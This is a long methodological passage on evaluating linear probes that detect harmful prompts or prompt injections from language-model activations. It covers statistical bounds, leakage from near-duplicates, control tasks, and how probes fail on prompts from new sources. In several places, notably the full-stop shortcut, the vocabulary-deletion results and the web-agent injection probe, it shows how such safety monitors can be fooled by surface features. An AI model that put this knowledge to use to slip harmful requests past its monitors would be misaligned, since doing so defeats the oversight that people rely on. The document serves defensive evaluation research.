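A split vote often marks a borderline case, but the researcher should check the members' scores before concluding that. If all the members rank the prompts in nearly the same order, the split may come from small differences in their offsets, and recalibrating the thresholds could remove it. If they rank the disputed prompt very differently, it has features that probes learned to use from only some training subsets, and adding similar prompts to the training data should help.

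Members sometimes disagree because the prompt itself is ambiguous. Kirsch and Gal point out that disagreement mixes this ambiguity with uncertainty about the right model. For example, members may split on a request for the symptoms of a particular poison because the labelling policy doesn't say whether such requests are harmful. Retraining won't settle that, so someone has to clarify the policy.

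When ensemble members disagree on a prompt, one practical option is to send it to human review. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if a system declines to decide whenever competing models conflict, its ambiguity is the share of cases it leaves undecided. In the example, that would be 40 of 1,000 prompts, or 4%. The errors among the other 960 would remain.

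*JuryProbe* (2026) shows that panels of language models judging factual claims can agree on wrong answers. In its test on claims involving numbers, a majority of the panel accepted 42.7% of the false ones. Sending only disputed claims to a stricter check missed the false claims that the panel had accepted unanimously. Sending accepted claims to the check reduced false acceptances to zero and required about half as many checks as verifying every claim.

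Probes can make similar mistakes. In Tsatsos's tests on an independent prompt set, probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If retrained probes wrongly flag most of the same prompts, few of these prompts will be counted as disagreements.

The researcher should therefore label a random sample of the unanimous prompts as well as the split ones. If a sample of 300 of the 960 unanimous prompts contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate among unanimous prompts. Combining this limit with the labels for the 40 split prompts gives the upper bound that couldn't be calculated from the votes alone.

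When every ensemble member disagrees with a prompt's label, the label is the first thing to check. But correcting labels only where the probes appear to be wrong can raise their score but never lower it. To avoid this bias, a second person should also check a random sample of the prompts that the probes appear to get right, ideally without seeing the probes' votes.

If the label is correct, the researcher can write a dozen new prompts of the same kind and run the ensemble on them. If every member misclassifies most of them, that would suggest the pool has too few prompts of this kind, which re-splitting can't fix.

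## What inside the pool can make the score look better than it is?

Cross-validation trains and tests every probe on prompts from the same pool, so anything unusual about the pool, or about how the researcher used it, affects the score. Picking the best-scoring layer can inflate the score substantially, and so can near-duplicate prompts. A large activation vector doesn't inflate a score measured on held-out prompts, even though a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost anything.

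### Why a perfect training score means nothing

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result by adding one point at a time. Let S(p, N) be the number of separable labellings of p points in N dimensions, using boundaries through the origin. Now add another point. If a boundary that fits the old labels can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so S(p, N − 1) of the old labellings produce two, and

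S(p + 1, N) = S(p, N) + S(p, N − 1)

Applying this repeatedly gives

S(p, N) = 2 Σ (from i = 0 to N − 1) C(p − 1, i)

where C(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of p − 1. There are 2^p labellings in total. When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and S(p, N) equals 2^p, so a boundary exists for every labelling. When p is 2N, exactly half of the labellings are separable. The probe's offset counts as one extra dimension.

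A probe with 4,096 weights could fit about half of all possible labellings of 8,200 prompts, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the labels mean anything. Cover's theorem, which gives this figure, requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any 4,096 or fewer of them are linearly independent. Exact duplicates break this condition, and no boundary can separate two copies of a prompt that have opposite labels.

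If the researcher first compressed each prompt's activations to 50 numbers without using the labels, a flat boundary could separate fewer than one in 10^36 of the possible labellings of 320 prompts. A perfect training score would then be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

### What shuffled labels can rule out

A boundary fitted to random labels does not generalize to new prompts. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a linear probe with 107,520 inputs on shuffled labels. It ranked its training examples perfectly, but its AUROC on test examples with their real labels was 0.492. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) measured cross-validated AUROCs of 0.495 to 0.500 with shuffled labels and at least 0.9997 with the real ones.

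A probe that had only memorised its training prompts would label about half of the test prompts correctly. Its chance of getting all 80 right in even one fold would be about one in 10^24. So memorisation can't explain a perfect cross-validated score unless the test prompts are near-copies of training prompts.

The shuffled-label test, also called a permutation test, makes this comparison for a particular pool. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it on probes that predict whether Llama 3.3 70B will answer a prompt directly or do something else, usually ask a clarifying question. The probes used 8,192 activations and only 100 prompts, so a perfect training fit was guaranteed. For each layer, the study shuffled the labels 200 times and reran the whole procedure each time, including the choice of regularisation strength. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled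 scores, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles.

Rerunning the whole procedure on the shuffled labels gives the shuffled scores the same benefit from tuning as the real score. But the test rules out very little, because shuffling destroys every connection between prompts and labels, including shortcuts. A probe that only recognises the words "how to" would pass as easily as one that recognises harm.

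Random directions can also average an AUROC of 0.5 while varying widely. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on one dataset to detect conflicts between a text and what the model already believes, then applied them to 170 claims from another task. The AUROC was 0.84 at one layer, but random directions can score that high on those claims. At the last layer, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91, and the upper limit was similar at the layer that scored 0.84. Random directions are therefore a more demanding baseline than 0.5 when a researcher applies an existing probe to a small, structured test set.

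### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) shuffled labels in a more targeted way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

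A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have done nearly as well by memorising words.

For a harmfulness probe, the equivalent of a word is a prompt family, a group of prompts with a common template, topic or wording. Suppose the example pool has 40 families of ten. The researcher gives all ten prompts in a family the same random label, then runs the usual 5-fold cross-validation. A score well above 50% would mean that a probe can pass this test by recognising families it trained on. Ordinary label shuffling wouldn't reveal this, because it gives prompts in the same family conflicting labels.

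*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, separately within each fold. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

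*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe, since the activations may already contain what the control task requires. This distinction matters less for a harmfulness probe, because a test that can be passed by recognising families is too easy, whether the probe learned to recognise them or the language model already did.

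If every harmful prompt in the pool contains a trigger word and no harmless one does, a probe can get high selectivity just by detecting that word. So *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the target property, at least when that property is harmfulness.

### Picking the winning layer

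A researcher can choose among dozens of layers, several token positions and many regularisation strengths. Choosing the combination with the best score on the test prompts makes the reported score too high, because that combination did best partly by luck.

Suppose the probe at each layer has a true accuracy of 95%. The chance that one such probe labels a fold of 80 prompts perfectly is

0.95^80 = 1.7%

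If a model has 32 layers and their probes make independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.95^80)^32 = 41%

Each layer adds to the output of the layer before it, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to mislabel the same prompts. If all 32 probes made identical errors, the chance of a perfect score would stay at 1.7%. The real chance is somewhere between that and the figure for independent probes.

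Picking the best of 32 probes can't turn 95% accuracy into 400 correct predictions out of 400, but it can hide smaller error rates. If the probes are independent and each has 99% accuracy, the best one gets all 400 right 44% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a single probe.

The error bound can allow for the search by dividing its 5% allowance by the number of candidates. For frozen probes and 400 independent prompts, the new bound solves

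(1 − e)^400 = 0.05/32

This gives 1.6% instead of 0.75%, and the bound holds however the layers are correlated. Searching over 32 layers, two token positions and five regularisation strengths makes 320 candidates and raises the bound to 2.2%. The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the count has to include every combination the researcher tried, even unreported ones.

Reporting the score at every layer also helps. If one layer scores 100% and the others about 95%, the best one was probably lucky, but if 20 layers score 100%, the choice of layer hardly matters. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 0.866, but it was between 0.83 and 0.87 at every tested layer from 36 to 76, which is more convincing than the peak alone. Li and colleagues fixed their regularisation strength in advance and later tried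 six values over five orders of magnitude. The AUROC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998, so a lucky setting couldn't explain their result.

### Choosing inside the training folds

A better solution is to make the choice without using the prompts that will provide the score. In the example pool, the researcher would:

1. Set aside one fold of 80 prompts.
2. Use cross-validation within the other 320 to compare all the layers, token positions and regularisation strengths.
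3. Train a probe with the winning combination on all 320.
4. Label the 80 prompts that were set aside.
5. Repeat for the other four folds.

The layout resembles Bates and colleagues' nested cross-validation, but here the inner folds are used to choose settings rather than to measure uncertainty. The search may select different layers in different outer folds, which is fine because the score measures the whole procedure, including the search. The researcher then runs the same search on all 400 prompts to build the final probe.

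*Masked by Consensus* (2026) follows this scheme with ten outer folds and chooses between two regularisation strengths by 3-fold cross-validation within each training part. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also chooses its regularisation strength this way but scores each layer separately, so its result for the peak layer still reflects some selection.

On an easy pool, many combinations will tie at 100% in the inner folds. The researcher needs a rule for breaking ties without using the outer folds. The rule could be to take the middle layer among those tied, or to compare a finer measure such as log loss, which penalises probabilities far from the correct label and can differ between probes that are all 100% accurate.

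A shuffled-label test of whether any layer contains a signal can account for the search across layers by repeating that search after each shuffle. Yen shuffled the labels 2,000 times, recorded the best AUROC across 21 layers each time, and compared the best real AUROC with those maxima. But the layer that scores best on the training dataset may not be the best elsewhere. Yen's layer-20 probe averaged 0.88 held-out accuracy on its own dataset and had an AUROC of 0.63 on the claims from the other task. The layer-28 probe averaged 0.82 held-out accuracy and had an AUROC of 0.98 on those claims.

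Less formal choices can inflate the score in the same way. A researcher who drops "confusing" prompts after seeing which ones the probe got wrong, or rewrites prompts until the probe gets them right, is fitting the pool to the probe. No arrangement of inner folds can correct for this, because the changes affect every fold. Correcting for it requires testing the probe on prompts that played no part in these decisions.

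### How repetitive the usual prompt sets are

AdvBench is the most striking example of repetition. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity between every pair of its prompts. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts were near-identical to another one, and at 0.99 more than 11% were almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, or fewer than 60 of the 520 prompts. In a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, nearly 94% were unique at that threshold.

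*LJ-Bench* (2026) found that AdvBench has 24 prompts about bombs, many of which differ by only one or two words. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner described many AdvBench prompts as only superficially different, and another said that most BeaverTails sentences restate the same harmful actions. HarmBench does better in Golchin and Wetter's comparison, but 16% of its prompts are still duplicates at the 0.85 threshold, compared with 3.5% in a matched sample of GSM8K.

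A pool of 200 prompts drawn at random from AdvBench will be somewhat less repetitive than the full set. If a prompt in the pool has one near-copy in AdvBench, there is a 38% chance that the copy is also in the pool. A researcher who picks prompts by topic may include whole groups of near-copies.

The researcher can find families by computing an embedding (a vector that represents meaning) for each prompt and linking prompts whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, used a threshold of 0.85 to remove near-duplicates, and a manual check then reduced the remaining 368 prompts to 322. The same rule can be used to group prompts without removing any. The right threshold varies between embedding models, so it helps to try several and read some of the resulting groups. Prompts that share a template but differ in topic also belong in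 one family, but this method may miss them.

### Leakage and correlated errors

Near-duplicates cause two problems. One is leakage, in which the probe trains on near-copies of its test prompts. If the pool consists of families of ten near-duplicates, ordinary folds put an average of about seven of each test prompt's nine siblings in the training set. The probe may then label the test prompt correctly just because it resembles them. Leakage therefore makes the score overestimate accuracy on new families.

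Leakage can also lower a score if near-copies have opposite labels. Yen's training data consisted of paired versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. When Yen split the rows at random, many test rows had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set, and accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%. JailbreakBench and XSTest prompts also come in contrasting pairs, so splitting them at random could raise or lower the score.

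Errors within a family also tend to occur together, even when there is no leakage. Suppose the researcher freezes a probe and tests it on 400 prompts, ten from each of 40 new families. If the probe misclassifies one bomb prompt, it will probably misclassify the other nine. The score is still correct on average over many such tests, but its confidence interval is wider than it would be with 400 unrelated prompts.

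For families of m prompts, with a correlation r between the errors of any two members, the variance of the average error is

Var(ē) = (σ²/n) [1 + (m − 1)r]

where σ² is the variance of a single error. The n prompts therefore carry about as much information as this many independent ones, the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

For 400 prompts in 40 families of ten with r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 400/5.5, or about 73. With no errors, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 4% on the error rate, instead of the 0.75% it would give for 400 independent prompts. The table gives both figures for other cases, all with 400 prompts and no errors.

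| Prompts per family | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 364 (0.8%) | 267 (1.1%) | 200 (1.5%) |
| 5 | 286 (1.0%) | 133 (2.2%) | 80 (3.7%) |
| 10 | 211 (1.4%) | 73 (4.0%) | 40 (7.2%) |

The bounds for each class rise as well. If the 200 harmful prompts form 20 families of ten with r = 0.5, they count as 36 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the share of harmful prompts that the probe misses rises from 1.5% to 7.9%.

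The 4% bound is cautious because it is close to the highest that any pattern of errors with this value of r gives. The formula matches the variance of the score, but the chance of a perfect score also depends on how errors cluster. Suppose that in half of the families, chosen at random, the probe gets all ten prompts right or all ten wrong, while in the other half its errors are independent. The correlation is still 0.5, but the bound falls to 1.4%.

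Researchers can't estimate r from a pool with no errors, so they have to assume a value, estimate it from a harder test set, or count families instead of prompts. If the probe makes no errors in 40 independent families, we can be 95% confident that it makes an error in at most 7.2% of families of this kind and size, and therefore that its error rate on individual prompts is also at most 7.2%. This bound is much weaker than 0.75%, but it doesn't require a value for r.

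### Grouped folds

Grouped cross-validation removes the leakage by keeping all of a family's prompts in the same fold. In the example, each fold would contain eight families, four harmful and four harmless. Every test prompt then comes from a family that was not in the probe's training data, so the score estimates accuracy on new families from the same source.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds prompts from templates by combining 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, with pairs of demographic terms such as "man" and "woman". It keeps all the sentences from one context in the same fold, and always keeps the two members of a pair together. A harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart also belong in the same fold, as in Tsatsos's XSTest folds.

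If the accuracy falls from 100% to 92% with grouped folds, the probe was probably relying on prompt families it had seen in training. If it stays at 100%, this kind of leakage wasn't responsible for the perfect score. Errors within a family can still be correlated, so the researcher should use the effective sample size or the number of families to calculate the bound.

Zolfaghari's study shows that a probe's score can depend on wording even when grouping barely lowers it. Its probes distinguished models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on plausible but wrong ones. In a side experiment, identical or highly similar activations had leaked between folds, and Zolfaghari fixed this by grouping. In the main experiment, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192, and in most models by less than 0.007. But when Zolfaghari tested the learned directions on paraphrased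 questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. A probe can still rely on a style of phrasing that all the questions share, because grouping only keeps particular questions apart.

### The cluster bootstrap

When the probe makes some errors on the test, the cluster bootstrap can widen the interval without an assumed value of r. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the researcher draws 40 whole families with replacement instead of 400 single results. Because prompts from the same family are always drawn together, the spread of the resampled scores reflects their correlation.

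Suppose a probe makes eight errors on the 400 prompts, an accuracy of 98%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Resampling by family gives 0.6 points if the errors are in eight different families, but 2.0 points if they are all in one family, with an interval from 94% to 100%. A reader who knows only the accuracy can't tell which case applies.

The same method also works when one item is scored several times. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had a panel of language models check each of 1,950 claims against evidence six times, with a different speaking order each time. Ji resampled by claim, so the six verdicts on a claim didn't count as six independent observations. Clustering makes little difference when the clusters are small. In Yen's data, 67 positive claims came from 63 people's biographies, and resampling by person gave almost the same interval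 as resampling by claim.

When the probe makes no errors, every family has a perfect score, so the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, just as the ordinary bootstrap does. Li and colleagues obtained several AUROC intervals from 1.000 to 1.000 and warn that these reflect a lack of variation within the test set and don't rule out uncertainty. For a perfect score, the researcher has to use a binomial bound based on the effective sample size or the number of families.

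### An AUROC of 0.998 from 20 test trajectories

Li and colleagues' study has many of these problems. They tested whether a model that operates web pages for a user has an internal signal for prompt injection in those pages. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks, called trajectories, through the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and planted one attack in each. They used 48 for training, 12 for validation and 20 for testing.

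For attacks shown as a visible banner, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. The test set had about 220 steps, but only 20 contained attacks, and steps in the same trajectory resemble each other. Li and colleagues therefore resampled whole trajectories, which gave an interval of 0.991 to 1.000. That interval reflects only the choice of test trajectories, not the uncertainty from training or from the small set of attack templates.

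Even with that interval, the result doesn't show that the probe detects malicious instructions. Li and colleagues checked this with a baseline that uses no model activations, only four numbers for each step: the step's position in the task, the task's length, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt is than the clean version. They applied it to the banners and to two kinds of attack hidden in text.

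| Attack | Probe AUROC | Metadata-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Visible banner | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Text in the page's code | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Text returned by a tool | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The baseline is always perfect on the text attacks, because planting text makes the prompt longer than its clean version. A deployed monitor would have no clean version for comparison. But in these two test sets, which Li and colleagues built, length alone reveals which prompt was attacked, so even a perfect probe score would not have shown that the probe detected anything beyond the added length.

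The metadata explained little of the banner result, so Li and colleagues made three matched controls. They put each on the same page, at the same step and in the same position as the real attack, with the same colours and, where there was text, the same font. They then ran the existing probe on the controls without retraining it.

| Banner content | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the attack against this control |
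|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe ranked gibberish above clean pages as reliably as it ranked real attacks above them, and it didn't separate gibberish from attacks. Most of the 0.998 score therefore seems to come from detecting a banner with text in it. The probe did tend to score attacks above harmless instructions, which suggests that it may also use some of the text's meaning.

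These comparisons are small. With 20 attacks and 20 controls, the interval around the 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference remains possible. The scrambled banners also kept the attack's characters and punctuation, and there were only five harmless instructions. Li and colleagues added these controls after seeing the headline result and present them as exploratory evidence from one model and one benchmark.

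An earlier control had misleadingly made the probe look specific to attacks. Li and colleagues had tested it on ordinary harmless banners, such as cookie notices and sale announcements, and it hardly distinguished these from clean pages (AUROC 0.537). Those banners differed from the attacks in colour, length and style as well as in content. When the harmless banners matched the attacks in everything except their words, the AUROC for distinguishing them from clean pages rose to 0.993.

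Similar checks are easy to run on a harmfulness probe. The researcher can train a simple classifier on each prompt's length, punctuation and first word, using the same folds as the probe. If that classifier also gets nearly everything right, results on this pool can't show that the probe detects more than such surface features. When the goal is to predict a larger model's behaviour, a small language model can be a stronger baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the behaviour of the 70-billion-parameter model with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, although the smaller model had produced none of the responses. Using the larger model's own activations raised the balanced accuracy to 0.866, and that gain of about 14 points is better evidence of an internal signal than the 0.866 itself.

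## What happens to near-perfect probes on prompts from another source?

Training a simple classifier on surface features such as length and punctuation exposes a shortcut only if the researcher includes the right feature. Re-splitting can't make up for a missed one, because a feature that correlates with the label throughout the pool will appear in both the training and test sets of every random split, and will help the probe as much in testing as in training.

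### A full stop that separates two datasets

While preparing AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. In the copies used for that study, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of Alpaca instructions ended in any punctuation mark. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped final punctuation from all prompts before fitting anything.

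If the example pool came from these two sets with the punctuation left in, a probe that reads the last token's activations could label essentially all 400 prompts correctly by detecting only the full stop. Its accuracy on any test fold would be the share of prompts in that fold where the presence or absence of a full stop matches the label. Averaged over random splits, that share equals the share in the whole pool, about 100%.

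Ensemble disagreement and shuffled labels wouldn't reveal the full-stop shortcut either, or any other shortcut present throughout the pool. Grouping prompts by topic wouldn't lower the score, because the full stop appears in every harmful topic.

None of the 200 HarmBench prompts in the same study ended in a punctuation mark. A full-stop detector would therefore miss them all, and would be about 50% accurate on an equal mix of HarmBench and Alpaca prompts.

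In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label children's chest X-rays from a public collection as normal or pneumonia, using only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in 5-fold cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496 on the collection's official test set, no better than guessing. Some earlier studies had merged the two parts and re-split them at random. Because most of the images come from the training pool, a random re-split would carry most of the link between file properties and labels into the new test set.

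### Probes that call new harmful prompts harmless

*False Sense of Security*, published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, tested harmfulness probes on prompts from other sources. The researchers trained a support vector machine, which in its linear form also draws a flat boundary, on the last token's activations from the final layer. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, so a typical pool had no more than 1,000. On a randomly held-out 20% of prompts, accuracy exceeded 98% for every combination of model and dataset.

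For the new-source test, the probes were trained on Alpaca as the harmless class and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. They were then tested on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and on HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the range of accuracies across seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
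|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The paper summarises these results as falls in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, although some falls on Dolly were only 4 points. The large falls are all on harmful prompts, most of which the probes labelled harmless. Probes on larger language models did no better, and for three of the models, probes on the first or middle layer gave similar results to those on the last.

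Each outside dataset contains only one class, so these accuracies depend on where the threshold lies. Even a probe that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one could score zero on new harmful prompts. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly prompts and none from HarmBench. At least 10.2% of Dolly prompts therefore scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the probe's AUROC on these two sets is at most 0.898. Whether the true AUROC is close to that limit or far lower, this probe would be useless as a monitor on these prompts, because it would miss every HarmBench prompt even at a 10% false-positive rate.

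When the researchers asked three of the language models whether a prompt was safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and nearly all the harmless ones, so the probes had missed a distinction that the models could make.

### Words, phrasing and an untrained model

To find out what the probes had learned instead, the researchers first trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences, without using a language model's activations. Their accuracy on the original sources ranged from 84% to 100%, and most combinations exceeded 95%. A probe's high score on these pools is therefore no evidence that it relied on anything more than words, though this doesn't prove that the probes did rely on words.

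The next experiment changed the meaning of prompts while keeping their form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the harmful originals flagged most of these cleaned prompts as harmful, labelling only 8% to 37% correctly. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

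The cleaned prompts are good evidence that phrasing matters. The rephrased ones are harder to interpret, because the probes in the new-source test labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless regardless of what they asked for. A probe that does this would also label harmless rephrased prompts correctly. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

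In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace rewrote both the harmful and the harmless prompts. They studied OLMo 3 7B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. For each of 39 checkpoints, they computed difference-of-means directions between Alpaca prompts and seven categories of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, using about 1,000 training prompts per category. The post has not been peer reviewed and carries an automated rejection notice from LessWrong, so its results need replication.

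Near initialisation, when the model's weights were essentially random, the probe's AUROC on held-out prompts was already about 0.9 or higher. A model at that stage can't represent harm, but different words still produce different activations, so a linear probe can separate prompts by their vocabulary. When another language model paraphrased the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. By the end of training, the AUROC was high on the paraphrased prompts too, which suggests that the trained model represents something beyond the original vocabulary.

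In a more extreme result, *The Illusion of Intent* reports that deleting the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the probes ranked malicious prompts below harmless ones in more than nine pairs out of ten, so the deletion reversed the ranking as well as removing a cue. This is possibly because the harmless prompts still contained words that the probes scored as malicious. The result is evidence that the probes relied heavily on vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how well they would do on natural prompts that lack those words.

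According to the same study, such probes often score almost perfectly across datasets too. Testing on prompts from a new source doesn't reveal a shortcut that works on both sources, and harmful prompts from different collections often contain the same alarming words.

### Eighteen datasets instead of two

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on a pool of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Most of the harmful prompts are attacks on language models, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails, but the pool also includes AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes are logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of the user's message.

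Ordinary 5-fold cross-validation mixes all the datasets, so each test prompt has hundreds or thousands of training prompts from its own source. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set aside every prompt from one dataset.
2. Train a probe on all the other datasets.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has served as the test set, then report the results separately and together.

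For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This pool of prompts is more than 250 times the size of the example pool, so a lack of prompts doesn't explain the drop.

The gap arises partly because the probe can use a prompt's source to predict its label. A linear classifier trained on the same activations identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 test datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and they supply 61% of the prompts. For those prompts, recognising the source is enough to get the label right. But the gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of classes, so the probes must also have used patterns within datasets that didn't carry over to other datasets.

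The average combines very different results from different sources. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, and 90.8% of AdvBench prompts, but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, although its cross-validated AUROC was 0.998.

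Training on related sources helped the probe much more than training on more prompts. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, even though the training pool still contained over 100,000 prompts. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources hardly closed the gap, changing accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One of them, removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, made the probe worse. Information about source and harm seems to overlap in the activations, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

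The 8-point gap is uncertain. The pooled AUROC compares scores from 17 different probes, and if some give systematically higher scores than others, pooling can make the ranking look worse than any single probe's. But when comparing the four models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on held-out datasets, which may make those results slightly optimistic.

### Probes that kept most of their accuracy

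Llorente-Saguer's directions, fitted on only 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, held up much better. Their average AUROC was 0.982, but 370 of the 670 harmful test prompts and 500 of the 750 harmless ones came from the same two sources as the training prompts, so the results by source are more informative.

| Harmful test prompts | Against Alpaca | Against safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (used for fitting) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
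| HarmBench (withheld) | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench (withheld) | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The average of the six results, weighted by number of prompt pairs, matches the overall 0.982. It is still 0.978 when both prompts in a pair must come from withheld sources. These directions clearly capture something that carries over from AdvBench to two other collections, and the full stop can't explain it.

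Performance still fell when the source changed. Against Alpaca, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.8% for AdvBench to 3.9% for HarmBench. The lowest result for any single model was 0.941, on JailbreakBench. Llorente-Saguer compared the directions with several baselines, including perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) and dedicated safety classifiers, but a classifier based only on how often each word appears would have tested more directly whether vocabulary explains the transfer.

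Tsatsos included a text-only baseline. On XSTest with grouped folds, the probes on four language models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using prompt length reached 0.508. The probes beat the best text-only classifier in every fold for every model, so on these prompts they must have used information that simple text statistics miss.

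Tsatsos then trained on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that language models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The test set contained 655 prompts that the benchmark labels toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but are labelled safe. AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 for the probes and to 0.640 for the text classifier. The weakest probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03, and the strongest by 0.20.

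At the default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged 29% to 42% of the safe ones that sounded harmful. They flagged 0% to 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors on its prompts may reflect a different standard for what counts as harmful.

### Why the studies disagree

HarmBench and AdvBench appear in three of these studies, so a rough comparison is possible. The results in the first two rows come from the final layer of the same language model.

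| Study and model | Harmful training data | Measure | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False Sense of Security*, Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | Share caught | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | All other harmful and mixed datasets | Share caught | 90.8% | 42.8% |
| Llorente-Saguer, 12 small models | 100 AdvBench prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | 0.992 | 0.961 |

The choice of metric could account for much of the contrast between the first and last rows. Suppose a probe's threshold is zero and its scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless prompts average −4 and harmful prompts from a new source average −1. The AUROC is then

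Φ(3/√2) = 0.983

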